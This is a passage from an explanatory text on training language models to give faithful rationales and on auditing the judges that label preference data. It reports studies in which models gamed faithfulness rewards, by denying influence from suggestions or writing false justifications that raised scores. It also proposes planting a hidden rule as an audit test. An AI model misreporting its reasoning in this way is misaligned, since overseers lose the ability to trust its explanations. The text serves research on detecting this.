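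They used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, on 50,000 such examples, plus 10,000 ordinary instruction examples to preserve the models' other skills. An explanation passed the test if editing the text as the explanation indicated changed the model's answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model classifying the sentiment of tweets, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% in the first style, from 11.0% to 20.4% in the second and from 30.3% to 59.5% in the third.

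In a sample of 1,000 constructed explanations for the same model, only 30.4% passed in the first two styles, because removing one word often leaves enough evidence for the same answer. Training on the correct classifications did not produce similar gains, so the explanations themselves must have helped. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the 13B model's score in the third style fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

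Doi and colleagues also found that training in one style improved the others. For example, a model that learned to name the decisive word became better at replacing it. This is some evidence that the model was not merely imitating a format, although all three tests depend on finding a word whose removal or replacement changes the answer.

### Which measures improve together

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested more systematically whether training on one measure improves others. The work also forms a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples 40 chains of thought for a question, scores them with one measure and pairs the highest with the lowest. After DPO or fine-tuning, the other measures serve as tests. Five measures supplied labels:

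- Early answering cuts off a third of the rationale.
- Added mistake changes a word in one step to its opposite and has the model rewrite the rest.
- Filler replaces the whole rationale with dots.
- Paraphrase rewords the first part and has the model continue from there.
- Unlearning trains a temporary copy of the model to forget the content of one step, repeats this for every step, and counts how often the answer changes.

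The first three reward a large drop in the probability of the original answer, assuming that damaging a rationale should lower that probability if the model relied on it. Paraphrase rewards a stable probability, because the meaning has not changed.

Sun and colleagues used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The table, compiled from their detailed results, shows how many of the six model and question-set combinations improved after DPO.

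| Measure behind the labels | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrase | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Added mistake | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Filler | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Paraphrase | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Unlearning | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

DPO improved the measure it trained on in 29 of 30 cases. Scores on early answering and filler tended to rise together, as one might expect, since both tests remove text. Training on labels from unlearning or paraphrase improved the other measures most often, in 20 of 24 cases each. Unlearning takes about 20 minutes of computing per instance, compared with about 5 seconds for paraphrase.

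The added-mistake and paraphrase scores conflict most clearly. Training on added mistake worsened the paraphrase score in five of six cases, although training on paraphrase improved the added-mistake score in five of six. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to damaged reasoning may also react to harmless changes in wording. Many of the changes in both directions were small, and the error estimates cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

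They also read the rationales whose scores had risen most. Many of the improvements came from closer agreement between the reasoning and the answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to say which of four wheels would stop a car fastest, and chose the one with wet brake pads. Its original rationale argued for dry pads, which were not an option. After DPO, the model supported its answer with the false claim that water increases friction because it "acts as a bonding agent". The early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92, although the answer was still wrong.

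Eight other large gains appeared only when faithfulness was measured by adding a mistake to the rationale. The original rationales contained redundant detail, and training shortened them from an average of 899 characters to 730. A wrong word may matter more in a short rationale than in one that repeats the point elsewhere. So labels from this measure could favour brevity even without a reader who prefers short rationales.

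#### Merging models

Since each measure seemed to capture something different, Sun and colleagues tried combining models trained on different measures. DPO had trained a small set of weights added to each model, so they could combine two models by adding their weight changes together, without further training. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B for one dataset. The paraphrase score is best at zero, and higher is better for the other scores.

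| Model | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| The last two merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Merging more than doubled the scores for early answering and filler, but all six merged models tested did worse on paraphrase than the untrained model. Some or all of the gains could come from a larger step in one direction rather than from combining two skills, because the two sets of changes were moderately similar and adding them moves the model further in the direction they share. Scaling up one set alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the larger step.

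### Training the answer to follow the written steps

We can close a gap between a rationale and the reasoning behind an answer by changing the rationale to describe the reasoning, or by changing the reasoning to follow the rationale. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Breaking the Chain*. They studied tasks in which a model fills in a structure, such as a checklist, before answering, and a fixed rule determines which answer the structure implies.

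In the loan case, the model might write "debts within limit: no; missed payments within limit: yes; time in job sufficient: yes". The rule is to approve only if all three are "yes". If someone changes the first entry to "yes" and the model still refuses, it is not relying on the checklist. Somov and colleagues made such edits for 12 models on four tasks. They measured how often a model's answer matched the structure it had written, and how often the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit.

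The second figure was usually much lower. Larger models did not always do better, since a capable model may not need the structure. When a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters traced the steps of a computer program, its answer matched its trace 74% of the time, but matched it both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The model could apparently work out the result directly from the code.

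In each DPO pair, the chosen response followed the edited structure and the rejected one kept the original answer. The rule determines which answer follows from the edit, so no judge was needed.

| Task | Qwen 3 8B: accuracy | Qwen: matches own structure | Qwen: matches before and after edit | Llama 3.1 8B: matches before and after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
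| Checking claims | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| Checking statements against tables | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Tracing programs | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

Qwen got much better at following edited marking schemes. In the claim-checking task, it became more accurate and its answers agreed more often with its own checklists, but it did not get better at following edits. Among the answers that agreed with the original checklist, the share that also followed the edit fell from 43% to 31%. Anyone who looked only at unedited outputs would have concluded that the rationales had become much more reliable.

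Prompting was less dependable than DPO. Telling Qwen to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised its combined score from 0.52 to 0.63 for chemistry but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for claims. When the model passed its structure to a program that applied the rule, the gap nearly disappeared in most cases. But the model then only has to copy the checklist, so this method controls the decision without teaching the model to reason from what it writes.

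This training suits settings where an expert may correct the checklist and expects the answer to change. It is a drawback when the checklist is wrong, because some of the pairs teach the model to follow an edited checklist over the evidence.

### Reading the reasoning from the model's activations

A label can also depend on the model's internal activations. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used linear probes to detect whether a model was following a particular strategy, then checked whether its chain of thought indicated the same strategy. They did this for three tasks:

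- In two-hop questions, the strategy is to identify a linking fact, such as the name of someone's spouse before the name of the spouse's mother.
- In multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, it is to use the hint.
- In two-digit multiplication, it is to add the partial products written in the rationale instead of recalling the answer.

To obtain training labels for the multiplication probe, Hong and colleagues altered a partial product while the model was writing. For 62 × 79, the partial products are 558 and 4,340, which add up to 4,898. If they changed 558 to 561 and the model then wrote 4,901, it was using the written numbers, but if it still wrote 4,898, it was not. The probe learned to predict whether the model would use the written numbers from the activations just before the sum.

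The alignment score averages two F1 scores, one for cases where the probe detects the strategy and one for cases where it does not. A score of 1 would mean that the probe and the text agree in every case. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters started with scores between 0.45 and 0.76.

To make DPO pairs, Hong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them for accuracy and for alignment, the match between the probe and the text. They paired the three highest-scoring responses with the three lowest and dropped ties. Rewarding accuracy alone left alignment close to its starting level or lower, while rewarding alignment alone reduced accuracy on the two-hop and hint tasks.

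With both parts, DPO raised alignment for every model on every task. On the hint task, for example, Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.574 to 0.729 and Qwen3-8B from 0.586 to 0.707. Fine-tuning only on responses in which the probe and the text agreed worked better than DPO on two-hop questions, where it raised Qwen3-8B from 0.511 to 0.712 and DPO raised it only to 0.549. Training on consistent rationales can therefore be enough without rejected ones, contrary to what the ECQA experiment suggested.

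#### Checks with other tools

Hong and colleagues repeated the measurements with a second tool for each task. On two-hop questions, DPO's average gain across the three models was 0.066 with the probe and 0.075 with the tuned lens, a method that translates internal activations into predicted words. The tuned lens was not trained on the task's labels, so this is good evidence that the gain is not specific to the probe.

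The other two checks are less independent. For hints, the second tool measured whether the hint changed the answer, which the probe had learned to predict. For multiplication, it measured the model's attention to the partial products, but Hong and colleagues had used the results of the altered-number test to choose which parts of the attention mechanism to examine. The average gains on multiplication were 0.087 with the probe and 0.072 with attention. Most of the attention gain came from Llama, while Qwen and Gemma gained only 0.028 and 0.018.

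Direct intervention gave stronger evidence for multiplication. Hong and colleagues took the cases that had become more faithful according to the probe and replaced the partial products with wrong values. This changed the output in 29% of these cases before training and 72% after, so the models had begun to use the numbers they wrote. The increase across the whole test set was smaller, as expected, because it also included cases that had not seemed to improve.

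On the hint task, the most common improvement in Qwen3-8B after training was that it stopped mentioning hints that had not influenced it. The judge that read the rationales counted any sign that the model was aware of the hint as an acknowledgement, including "Your initial thought of (D) is incorrect". If the probe found no influence, that sentence counted as a mismatch, and the training discouraged it. Dropping such sentences raises the score without revealing any hidden influence, and it removes a courteous and accurate correction.

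### When the label is also the test

A faithfulness score combines real faithfulness with whatever else affects the measurement. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the score difference between the chosen and rejected rationales comes from real faithfulness. If the unwanted part has three times the variance of the real part, only a quarter does. A model trained with DPO can learn to increase either part, and the same measurement cannot show which one it learned to increase, even on new questions.

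A model that explains its behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which a model saw a suggested answer and had to state whether it had relied on it. A counterfactual test determined which statement was correct. The suggestion had no influence on about 79% of responses, so a model that always denied using it would earn most of the reward. During training, the model acknowledged the suggestion in only 2% to 5% of the cases where it had influenced the response. The model also became more accurate, and it could earn further reward by ignoring the suggestion, because its denials were then true.

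Ignoring a misleading suggestion is a good outcome, but it does not teach the model to report an influence that remains. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar reward for mentioning a factor exactly when a counterfactual test shows that it influenced the decision. If most factors had no influence, the model could again earn reward without learning to report those that did. The design includes a test of whether the behaviour carries over to kinds of edits not used in training.

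Keeping the explained model fixed removes this shortcut. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains one model to explain the scores of a separate reward model. The explainer proposes a feature that might account for the reward model's preference between two responses. The researchers add the feature to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and use the resulting score changes to make DPO pairs. The explainer cannot make a false explanation true by changing the reward model, but it can still learn to propose features whose edits happen to change something else, such as length.

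A second measure of faithfulness is more useful the less its errors are related to those of the first. Cosine similarity on the same LIME vectors is a weak check, and the tuned lens is a stronger one. If the second measure shows no gain, the first gain may have been an artefact, or the two may measure different things. The LIME and LIG results fit either explanation.

Planting a reason in the model would make the failure easier to interpret. A developer could train a copy of the bank's model to refuse applications from certain postcodes, then give it the same faithfulness training and check whether its rationales start to cite the postcode. The developer would need to plant the rule without teaching the model how to explain it, and keep the results out of the labels. Existing metrics did poorly on Zaman and Srivastava's edited models, so it would also make sense to check that a measure can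 find the planted reason before using it to label thousands of pairs.

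## Checking the labels against people

An auditor can test a faithfulness measure by planting a known reason in a model. For qualities that a reader can judge, such as factual correctness and logical support, it is simpler to have people label some of the same pairs and compare their labels with the model's. A few hundred pairs can reveal serious problems, but the result depends on how the auditor picks the pairs and what the raters see.

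### Designing the audit

Suppose a judge has labelled 20,000 pairs of loan rationales for a bank, and 2,000 of them are borderline, meaning the judge gave both rationales nearly equal scores. An auditor needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, plus extra borderline pairs, where errors are most likely. If the judge is wrong on 40% of the borderline pairs and 10% of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%, or 13%. But a sample of 200 random pairs and 100 extra borderline ones would contain about 66 errors, or 22%, because borderline pairs are overrepresented. The auditor therefore has to calculate separate error rates for the borderline pairs and the rest, and weight each by that group's share of the full dataset.

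Raters also need a written rubric that defines each label, ideally written after a pilot has exposed ambiguous cases. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), raters received the judge's exact prompt, so disagreements could not come from different instructions. But this only tests whether the judge follows its prompt. If the prompt specifies "helpful" rationales and the designers wanted logically sound ones, the judge and raters could agree perfectly while assessing the wrong quality.

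Raters should not see the model's label before they choose their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators assign themes to quotes from community conversations. When annotators worked alone, the majority applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on the display. GPT-4's measured F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4 had not changed. The suggestions saved no time, and they made annotators agree more with one another because everyone saw the same ones.

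*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a milder effect. Hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made annotation take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. But the study had only two annotators. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators see the model's output only after making their own choice, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. This keeps the first set of human labels independent while still using the model's output to find things people missed.

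At least two people should label some of the same pairs, so that the judge's agreement with a person can be compared with the agreement between people. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and another labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels. On one of the harder distinctions, the judge agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other (kappa, defined below, was 0.52 for the judge and a person, and 0.54 for the two people). Without the second expert's labels, the 0.52 would have looked like a fault in the judge.

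The auditor should decide in advance which human answer counts as right when raters disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority on only 51%.

### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If there are two labels and the raters use the first for shares a and b of the items, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

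When preference pairs are shown in random order and ties are not allowed, each rater should pick the first response about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) mentions 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement, though many textbooks set the minimum at 0.80.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one label is rare. Suppose two raters check 200 rationales and each rejects 10, with only 3 in common. They agree on 93% of the rationales, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is only 0.26. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) therefore also reports an adjusted kappa, which for two labels sets chance agreement at 50%. In this example, the adjusted kappa would be 0.86. The raters agree on most rationales but rarely on which ones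 are bad, so an auditor should also publish the counts.

Correlation between scores can't replace a measure of agreement because, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out, it measures only a linear relationship. A judge that scores every rationale two points below a person correlates perfectly with that person but never gives the same score. With that judge, a filter with a minimum score, like the one in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, could reject rationales that would pass on the person's scores.

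### The AIMS study

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually detailed audit of a judge that made preference pairs. The researchers trained models to classify prompts as safe or harmful. Before giving the label, the model writes a one-sentence "intent" describing what the user is trying to achieve, which serves as a short rationale for the label. Their dataset, AIMS, contains 1,724 human-written intents and labels for 1,275 prompts.

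The researchers chose difficult prompts, to which a group of small classifiers had given an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students labelled 30 prompts in a pilot before the researchers finalised the guidelines. The students then saw only the prompt, not its original label or one another's answers. Their agreement on safe or harmful was moderate (kappa 0.55) on 225 prompts with more than one annotation, as one would expect for borderline cases.

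In each DPO pair, the chosen response is a human-written intent with its human label. The rejected response comes from a model already fine-tuned on AIMS. The researchers sampled an intent from this model, discarded the label that came with it, and asked the model for its most probable label given that intent. They then made two kinds of pair. One AIMS prompt, for example, describes a sharpshooter in a dystopian future and asks for tips on hitting targets in a video game. The annotator's intent was about improving one's aim in the game, and the label was safe. Rejected responses might look like this (both are invented):

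- Label-error pair: "Learn to shoot people accurately; harmful." The misreading leads to the wrong label.
- Intent-faithfulness pair: "Get a story about a sharpshooter; safe." The label is right, but the intent misses what the user wants.

A program can find the label-error cases by comparing labels. For the others, Gemma 3 27B rated how well the model's reading of the prompt's intent matched a person's: good, decent or bad. Only bad matches became rejected responses. "Faithfulness" here means agreement with a person's reading of the prompt.

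#### What 100 items can settle

To check the judge, an expert and a second person each rated 100 of its comparisons without seeing its verdicts or each other's ratings. The table combines good and decent matches into one category because neither leads to rejection.

| Raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert | 74% | 0.480 |
| Judge and second person | 66% | 0.320 |
| Expert and second person | 80% | 0.597 |

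Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.74 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.50

Ferrao and colleagues picked 50 comparisons that the judge had called bad matches and 50 that it had not. If the expert rejects a share q of the intents, chance agreement is therefore 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is.

The 74% has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100), or 4.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 83%. The judge is clearly better than chance, but the interval includes the 80% agreement between the two people. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 820 items.

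*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating what kind of randomness an interval represents. This interval covers the choice of items but not the choice of rater, and the judge agreed with the second rater only 66% of the time.

With two categories, three raters either all agree or split two to one. The published rates of agreement imply that all three agreed on 60 items, while the judge disagreed with the other two on 20, the second person on 14 and the expert on 6. If the expert is the standard, the judge made 20 errors that the second person avoided, and the second person made 14 that the judge avoided. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time, so the audit can't show that the judge is worse than a second person. If the second person is the standard, the judge made 20 errors that the expert avoided, and the expert made 6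 that the judge avoided, which is unlikely to be chance. The judge is therefore probably worse than the expert, though this comparison relies on one person's ratings.

The most important figure for training is the share of rejected intents that were actually bad. The expert also rejected 36 of the 50 intents the judge had marked as bad matches, so about 28% of the intents in the rejected pool may have been acceptable. The human intent may still be better in those pairs, so their preference labels are not necessarily wrong.

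The sample is a weaker guide to how many bad intents the judge misses. The expert rejected 12 of the 50 intents that the judge had accepted, so the judge caught 36 of the 48 that the expert rejected, or 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this rate "sensitivity". But if the judge rejected only 20% of intents in the full pool, with the same error rates among accepted and rejected intents, the expert would reject about 34% of all intents and the judge would catch only 43% of those. Kappa would fall to 0.38, although overall agreement would rise slightly to 75%.

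#### Why a better model does not vouch for the labels

A model's improvement after training on the labels is weak evidence that the labels are good, so it doesn't justify skipping the audit. The AIMS results show why. Ferrao and colleagues sampled ten pools of rejected candidates, trained a model on each, and selected the one that did best on two validation sets. The score below is the average F1 for detecting harmful prompts on five benchmarks.

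| Training | Selected model | Average over ten pools | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.792 | – | – |
| DPO on label-error pairs | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.010 |
| DPO on intent-faithfulness pairs | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.013 |

The selected models scored about 0.02 higher than supervised fine-tuning, but the averages over ten runs were 0.003 higher and 0.006 lower, differences too small to distinguish from noise. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here would be 0.810 and 0.806, close to the selected scores.

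The validation sets also came from the same two collections as two of the five benchmarks. The selected label-error model gained an average of 0.045 over supervised fine-tuning on those two benchmarks, but only 0.004 on the other three. Choosing the best model makes sense if the aim is to deploy it, but the result doesn't show that a new set of pairs made the same way would help.

The same problem affects the choice of judge. Ferrao and colleagues preferred Gemma to a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, because DPO with the larger model's labels had given worse validation results. If changing the pairs alone can move scores by 0.01 or more, comparing judges this way requires several runs per judge. The human audit tested only Gemma, so it can't show which of the two agrees better with people.

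### Making human effort go further

Expert time is expensive, so developers try either to use it where it will change the most labels or to extend a few human labels to many pairs.

#### Sending conflicts to experts

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, trained a model to detect unsafe content in other models' reasoning about images and text. Its responses contain an analysis followed by a verdict of safe, potentially harmful or harmful, so the analysis is a rationale for the verdict. Three different models first analysed each of the 9,862 training examples, and the votes determined what happened next:

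| Vote | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 4,625 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Two against one | 4,950 | DPO, with a majority analysis chosen and the minority one rejected |
| Three different verdicts | 287 | Three experts pick a correct analysis and a typical wrong one, for a second round of DPO |

People therefore resolved only 2.9% of the examples. The experts first rated 50 examples to agree on the criteria. They then reached a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.74 on fully split cases.

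Xiang and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, instead of people to settle another kind of conflict. After the first round of DPO, they ran the trained model on its own DPO data and looked for verdicts that contradicted the labels. Qwen3-VL-Plus then judged which was correct. Where the trained model was wrong, its answer became a new rejected response, which produced 726 more pairs. The average F1 score rose from 90.7% after fine-tuning to 92.1% after the first round of DPO and 93.1% after the second. The second round used both the experts' pairs and these 726, so its gain can't be credited to the experts alone.

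On 150 random test items, the majority vote matched the experts 95% of the time. That figure covers both unanimous and split votes, but only split votes became DPO pairs. If half the items had split votes and every unanimous vote matched the experts, the split votes would match them about 91% of the time.

A more basic weakness is that people never see an error that all three models make. If all three accept a fluent analysis that overlooks something in the image, it is used for fine-tuning. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous cases. Even a small sample would help. If they found no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate would probably be below 3%.

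#### Learning from partial human labels

PUAudit, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, introduced, uses human-verified preferences to decide which of a judge's other labels to reverse. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen reward model converts each response into a vector. The method subtracts the losing response's vector from the winner's and scales the result to length 1, so each pair becomes a direction of improvement.
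2. It discards the verified pairs that look least typical, keeping about half.
3. It matches a fraction m of the judge's pairs to the verified ones at the lowest total cost, where pairs with similar directions are cheap to match. This is called partial optimal transport. The fraction should equal the share of the judge's labels that are right, which the developer estimates from verified pairs.
4. It reverses the judge's label on pairs with a weak match.

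The table shows how often the labels agreed with people before and after the correction.

| Judge and questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, programming | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B, miscellaneous | 37.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, programming | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, writing and translation | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, mixed | 78.0% | 80.0% |

The largest gain is less impressive than it looks, because reversing every label from a judge that is right on 37.6% of two-way choices would raise its accuracy to 62.4%. The strongest judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gained only 2 points.

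The method can also make labels worse. In tests averaged over four judges, the default reward model raised agreement from 69.4% to 73.9%, but another encoder lowered it to 61.3%, and a third reversed every label, lowering it to 30.6%. In a different test, agreement fell from 78.1% to 74.4% with only 1% of the verified pairs, but rose to about 81.5% with 2% to 60% of them.

The fraction m matters even more. In the same setting, agreement was 81.2% with m at 0.90 but 74.9% with m at 0.70. m should have been about 0.78, the share of labels that were correct. Interpolating between the two results gives about 77% agreement at that value, slightly worse than with uncorrected labels. A developer would need a separate set of human labels to confirm that the correction had helped.

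Zhang and colleagues designed PUAudit for cases where people review only some kinds of output, such as the most fluent, but they tested it on random splits of human-labelled data. Unlike DeDPO, PUAudit also assumes that good preferences point in similar directions. If most of the verified loan pairs favour detailed rationales, PUAudit may treat a pair that correctly favours a short one as an error and reverse it.

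### What human raters miss

Agreement with people is good evidence only if the people can judge the quality in question. A rater with 40 seconds per pair may prefer a fluent rationale to a clumsy but sound one, and a judge trained on human preferences may do the same. Their agreement would then be high because they share a bias. A second rater would not expose it, and the human baseline would make the judge look better. This differs from self-preference because it can happen even when neither the judge nor the raters wrote the text.

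An auditor can test whether raters favor polish over sound reasoning by planting pairs in which the better rationale is known, such as a sound, plainly written rationale and a polished version with an arithmetic error. If raters often choose the polished one, their labels are a poor standard for logical support. The test covers only weaknesses the auditor has thought of, whereas an automated search for the features that labels reward can find others.

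Faithfulness is even harder to judge, because readers cannot determine it from the text alone. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which parts of a chain of thought had influenced later parts. They removed one sentence at a time from two models' solutions to school mathematics problems and checked whether a later sentence changed. Then they showed 80 people with university degrees the later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had affected it.

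The participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and those who took longer did no better. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only about 40% of those questions. An auditor who measured only agreement would have wrongly considered these questions the reliable ones.

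In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gives that distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing it changed what the model wrote next, though not necessarily how it solved the problem, so the test may partly measure sensitivity to wording. The test also measures how sentences influence each other, whereas an audit of faithfulness would need to establish what determined the answer. Someone who sees only the text is unlikely to find that easier to judge.

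Raters could pick out the unfaithful loan rationales if the auditor showed them the postcode reruns, but the evidence about the model would then come from the reruns.

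## Finding out what a set of labels rewards

A judge that responds only to length may still match careful readers on most pairs, so agreement with people does not show why a labeller made its choices. An auditor who can still run the labeller can edit one feature of a pair and see whether the label changes. An auditor who has only the finished dataset has to search the labels for patterns, or train models on altered copies of them.

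### Changing one thing at a time

A probe is an edited pair for which the auditor knows in advance whether the label should change. The easiest probe is to show the labeller each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A labeller that picks the same position both times has probably not responded to the texts. The auditor should count these repeated picks separately for each position. If the labeller picks the first position both times in 30 pairs and the second both times in 5, it has a position bias, whereas counts of 18 and 17 would suggest that it is guessing on close pairs.

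To test whether a labeller rewards length, the auditor pads the losing rationale with sentences that repeat what it already says. If the padded rationale wins, the labeller has rewarded length. If it still loses, the labeller may have rightly marked down the repetition, and could still favour longer text that looks useful. It therefore helps to check unedited pairs of nearly equal length as well. If rationales that cite figures win 75% of all pairs but only 52% of the length-matched ones, length explains most of their success.

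The differences in length can be large. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 pieces of high-reward model reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The median length is 1,211 words in the high-reward group and 453 in the low-reward group. Almost any feature that is more common in long texts would separate the two groups.

A restyling probe tests whether the labels reward presentation. It rewrites the losing rationale in more polished prose, or adds headings and bullet points, without changing its claims. Someone has to check that the claims are unchanged, because a model that rewrites a rationale may also repair its argument.

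The fourth probe puts a false step into the winning rationale but keeps its confident tone. In the loan case, the auditor could change "which is 45%" to "which is 35%". The rationale then contradicts its own refusal, but its length and style stay the same. If the other rationale is sound, the label should switch, and a labeller that doesn't switch it is not following the argument.

Here are invented results for a judge that labelled 200 pairs of loan rationales, all with a sound loser:

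| What the auditor changes | Correct response | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the judge runs again) | Keep the label | 10 (5%) |
| The order | Keep the label | 24 (12%) |
| The loser's length | Keep the label | 46 (23%) |
| The loser's style | Keep the label | 18 (9%) |
| One step in the winner, now false | Switch the label | 84 (42%) |

The first row measures the judge's noise, the baseline for the other rows. Padding changed 18 percentage points more labels than rerunning did, which is far too many to be chance. The style result is only 4 points above the noise, about 1.6 standard errors, so the auditor would need more pairs to tell whether style affects the labels. The worst result is in the last row, where the judge still preferred a rationale that contradicted itself in 116 of the 200 pairs, so its labels are a poor guide to logical support.

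Counting changed labels can miss a mild bias, because an edit changes the label only if the judge rated the two rationales closely enough. If the judge gives scores, the average change in score is more sensitive. A judge that adds half a point for every 100 words of padding has a length bias even if few of its labels change.

Some labellers also receive evidence about the model, such as the results of a counterfactual test. To check whether a labeller uses this evidence, the auditor can swap the test results between the two texts without changing the texts. If the label stays the same, the labeller has not used the evidence.

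A labeller can pass all of these probes and still produce labels that reward something unwanted. For example, in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, GPT-4.1's labels spread a word that the model itself did not favour, because the better responses contained it. Probes test the labeller on edited pairs, so to find a link like this between a word and the better responses, the auditor has to examine the pairs that will be used for training.

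### Recovering principles from labels

Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis starts with a written criterion and makes pairs to fit it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction. They start with labelled pairs and look for a short list of principles, a "constitution", from which a language model can reproduce the labels. Formally, they want the constitution c that maximises

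agreement(original labels, labels from a model that follows c)

where c contains at most n principles. Their method has five steps:

1. Propose. A language model sees one pair and its label, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each principle into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
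3. Sample. The method keeps one random principle from each cluster, which removes most duplicates.
4. Test. For every pair, a language model decides whether each principle favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply.
5. Filter. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do not help to predict the labels. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

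To check the constitution, Findeis and colleagues had a model read it and then label pairs that were not used to make it. Their main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. They drew 65 pairs for finding principles and another 65 for testing, and repeated this six times.

| Labels to reconstruct | GPT-4o without a constitution | GPT-4o with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
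| Original human labels | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same labels, all reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The first row shows why high accuracy is weak evidence that a constitution describes what the labels reward. GPT-4o's default judgments already match most of these labels, and it reproduces them slightly better without any principles. When the labels are reversed, those default judgments would match only 26.9% of them, so the higher accuracy with the constitution must come at least partly from its principles.

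The constitution may not have supplied much information, though. Reversing all of GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts would give 72.3% agreement with the reversed labels, more than with the constitution, so a single instruction to pick the worse response could account for the result. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few contrary principles may lead the model to act against its usual preferences, even on pairs the principles do not cover. This explanation fits their experiment with arbitrary tastes less well. They made 30 pairs from three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the constitutions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement from 37.8% to 86.7%. But they tested the constitutions on the same pairs they had used to generate the principles.

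#### Finding biases

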